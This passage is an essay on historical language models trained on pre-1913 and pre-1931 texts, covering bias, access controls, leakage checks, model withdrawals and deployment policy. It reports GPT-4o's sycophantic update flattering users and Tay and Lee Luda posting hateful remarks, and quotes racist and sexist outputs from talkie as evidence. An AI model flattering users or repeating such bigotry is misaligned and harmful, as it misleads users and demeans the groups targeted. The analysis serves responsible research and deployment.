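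A model that reproduces the beliefs of 1913 will also reproduce the racism of that time. It still won't represent everyone alive then, because some people's writings were more likely to be published, preserved and digitised. Göttlich and colleagues report being warned, at a workshop they organised, that such models could therefore reproduce colonial hierarchies.

When the project became widely known in December 2025, its page promised a "responsible access framework" that would give researchers the models for scholarly purposes "while preventing misuse" (quoted in the discussion thread *History LLMs*). One reader in that thread was disappointed that he wasn't included in the invitation to "interview" people from 1913.

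The framework might not prevent much. According to a summary by daily.dev, the team also plans to publish its training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). If the checkpoints include the finished models, anyone could bypass the framework. Even if they don't, a competent lab could use the data and code to train a similar model.

Restricting Ranke-4B would let the university see who uses its models and exclude people who misuse them, but it wouldn't keep models of this kind from the public. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues have openly released TypewriterLM, a larger model trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). People who only want a model from before the First World War can use that instead.

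*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other texts published before 1931. The developers chose that date because works published up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. In April 2026 they put a chat version online and publicly released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026). They say that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and can produce offensive outputs.

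Polay, Farr and Jack criticised the release in *The Archive is Not a Toy* in July 2026. Polay and Jack are doctoral students in history, and Farr in computer science. When a user asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it said no and added that Black and white people "should be kept separate". The three object that the chatbot presents such answers as the voice of 1930, although its sources probably came mostly from white, male and elite writers. Farr had asked Levine and Radford about gaps in their sources five months before the release, and she says they showed only vague interest.

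After the release, the developers added a second model that checks the conversation and hides flagged text behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and represents, at best, a narrow perspective. Someone trying to learn about 1930 would find that more useful than "potentially inappropriate", which doesn't indicate what is wrong with the answer as history. People who run the weights themselves would see neither the button nor a better warning on the website. Outsiders, including agaralon in *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)*, have already repackaged the weights for other software.

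The critics also point out that developers of modern chatbots routinely use post-training to reduce bigotry. The talkie team regards this as biasing the model, and the critics reply that the choice of texts had already biased it. The critics are right about the texts, but training talkie to give modern answers about race would destroy much of its value as evidence about the past. A broader collection of texts and a better label would address their complaint while preserving more of that value.

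Modern training has already influenced talkie to some extent. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of ready-made chat data. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that such feedback makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists like those on modern websites. Some later text also slipped into the training data, so talkie knows something about the Second World War and the United Nations.

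Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the first problem by building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in a source text published before 1913. To check for the second, they gave several models descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured how unexpected each model found the text:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the description. The models trained on old texts had higher surprise scores for events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's score changed comparatively little over time. A historian who wants to use a model's prejudice as evidence about 1913 needs a check like this, because the prejudice might otherwise come from a later text.

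The release of talkie has brought scholars some benefit. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. When it compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, talkie's base model did best in every category, but its chat version scored only 22.6 for knowledge, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model therefore seems more useful to researchers studying the language of the period than to members of the public who want to learn what happened.

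### The same sentence in three places

One of talkie's answers called women intellectually "inferior" to men. Suppose GPT-4chan and Ranke-4B gave the same sentence in reply to a neutral question, and all three models repeated it when the question was reworded. By the test described earlier, it would be an expressed view of each model.

Readers on /pol/ would take the sentence for another person's opinion. It would make sexism on the board look more common than it was, and readers could not decline to take part in the experiment. A historian using Ranke-4B would know which texts the model had learned from, and could compare its answers with those of the 1929 and 1946 versions to see whether attitudes had changed. She could treat the sentence as evidence and doubt it as she would a newspaper editorial.

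A visitor to talkie's website is somewhere in between. Polay and colleagues argue that a casual user has no reason to doubt that such an answer is a broadly accepted historical truth. That seems too strong, because the site calls talkie "an LM from 1930" and most adults know that attitudes have changed. Visitors are more likely to make the mistake of thinking that nearly everyone in 1930 agreed with the answer, including the women whose writings never reached a library.

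Whether the sentence is acceptable therefore depends mostly on the deployment. It would be defensible to run GPT-4chan on a locked computer in a laboratory that studies hate speech, but not to use Ranke-4B as a careers adviser. The model still matters if it leaks, because someone who wanted to harass people online would get more use out of a model fluent in current slurs than one that writes like a newspaper from 1913.

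### Faults that nobody intended

Most developers who withdraw a model never wanted it to express the objectionable views. Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. In January 2021 the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, a few weeks after launch. It had made hateful remarks about minorities, and the company had trained it on people's private messages. A better filter might have blocked many of both chatbots' offensive remarks, but it wouldn't have resolved the privacy complaint about Lee Luda.

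OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is more instructive, because the company published a detailed explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If this early assessment is right, testing each change separately could not have revealed the fault.

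OpenAI already had safety tests that could stop a launch, but these concentrated on harm by malicious users. It used its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The testers who felt that something was wrong therefore had only their impressions as evidence. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over those impressions.

He is right that OpenAI should have delayed the launch, but the testers' warning was vague. Some worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy. A company that abandoned every update a tester disliked would release very little, but it could hold an update for a few days when testers are uneasy, while staff find out what is bothering them and write a test for it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a short delay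 would have done little harm compared with the risk.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch and to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice, but said it would now announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

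OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. This might not have caught the April fault, because users in the original trial had liked the flattering version. OpenAI would have to ask volunteers about more than whether they enjoyed the conversation, such as whether the model had ever told them they were wrong. A preset trigger could have shortened the two days that OpenAI spent monitoring the update, but only if OpenAI had been measuring flattery.

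### Three settings

Suppose a city uses AI models in a public chatbot, a tool that screens job applicants and a closed archive for historians. Each model calls members of one ethnic group lazy in 1% of its answers to neutral questions about that group. The historians want the archive's model because it learned this from old newspapers.

| Measure | Public chatbot | Applicant screening | Closed research archive |
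|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Testers only until corrected | No live applications until tested | Registered researchers |
| Label | Little help to a person it insults | Doesn't make scores fair | Lists the sources and their gaps |
| Output filter | A useful second defence | Misses unequal scores | Would hide the evidence |
| New system prompt | A quick stopgap | Worth using only if tests improve | Keep it neutral and record it |
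| Retraining | Needed before full release | Needed if scores are unequal | Would spoil the model for research |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Too many confirmed insults | Lopsided results on paired CVs | Use outside the agreed purpose |

If residents ask the chatbot 10,000 such questions a month, it will insult the group about 100 times. The city should take it offline, since residents can still use the website or telephone an official. A new system prompt and a filter might make it safe enough for a small trial. Before a full release, the city should want a corrected model that gives no insulting answers to thousands of test questions the developer hasn't seen.

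Applicants may never read anything the screening model writes, so suppressing its opinion would achieve little. The city should treat the opinion as a warning and test the model with pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a name associated with the group. In 100 pairs where the two scores differ, a fair model would score the group's applicant lower in about 50, and the count would reach 65 in fewer than 1 in 500 tests. The city could therefore repeat the test every month and withdraw the tool if the count reaches 65. Withdrawal would protect only future applicants, so the city would also have to review the applications that the tool has already marked down.

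The archive can use its model as it is if the historians register, state their purpose and receive a description of which newspapers the model was trained on. A filter or retraining would remove what they came to study. The city should keep the model on its own computers and log how people use it. It should treat a historian's request for a copy of the weights as a request for public release, because a signed agreement would let the city penalise a leak but not reverse it.
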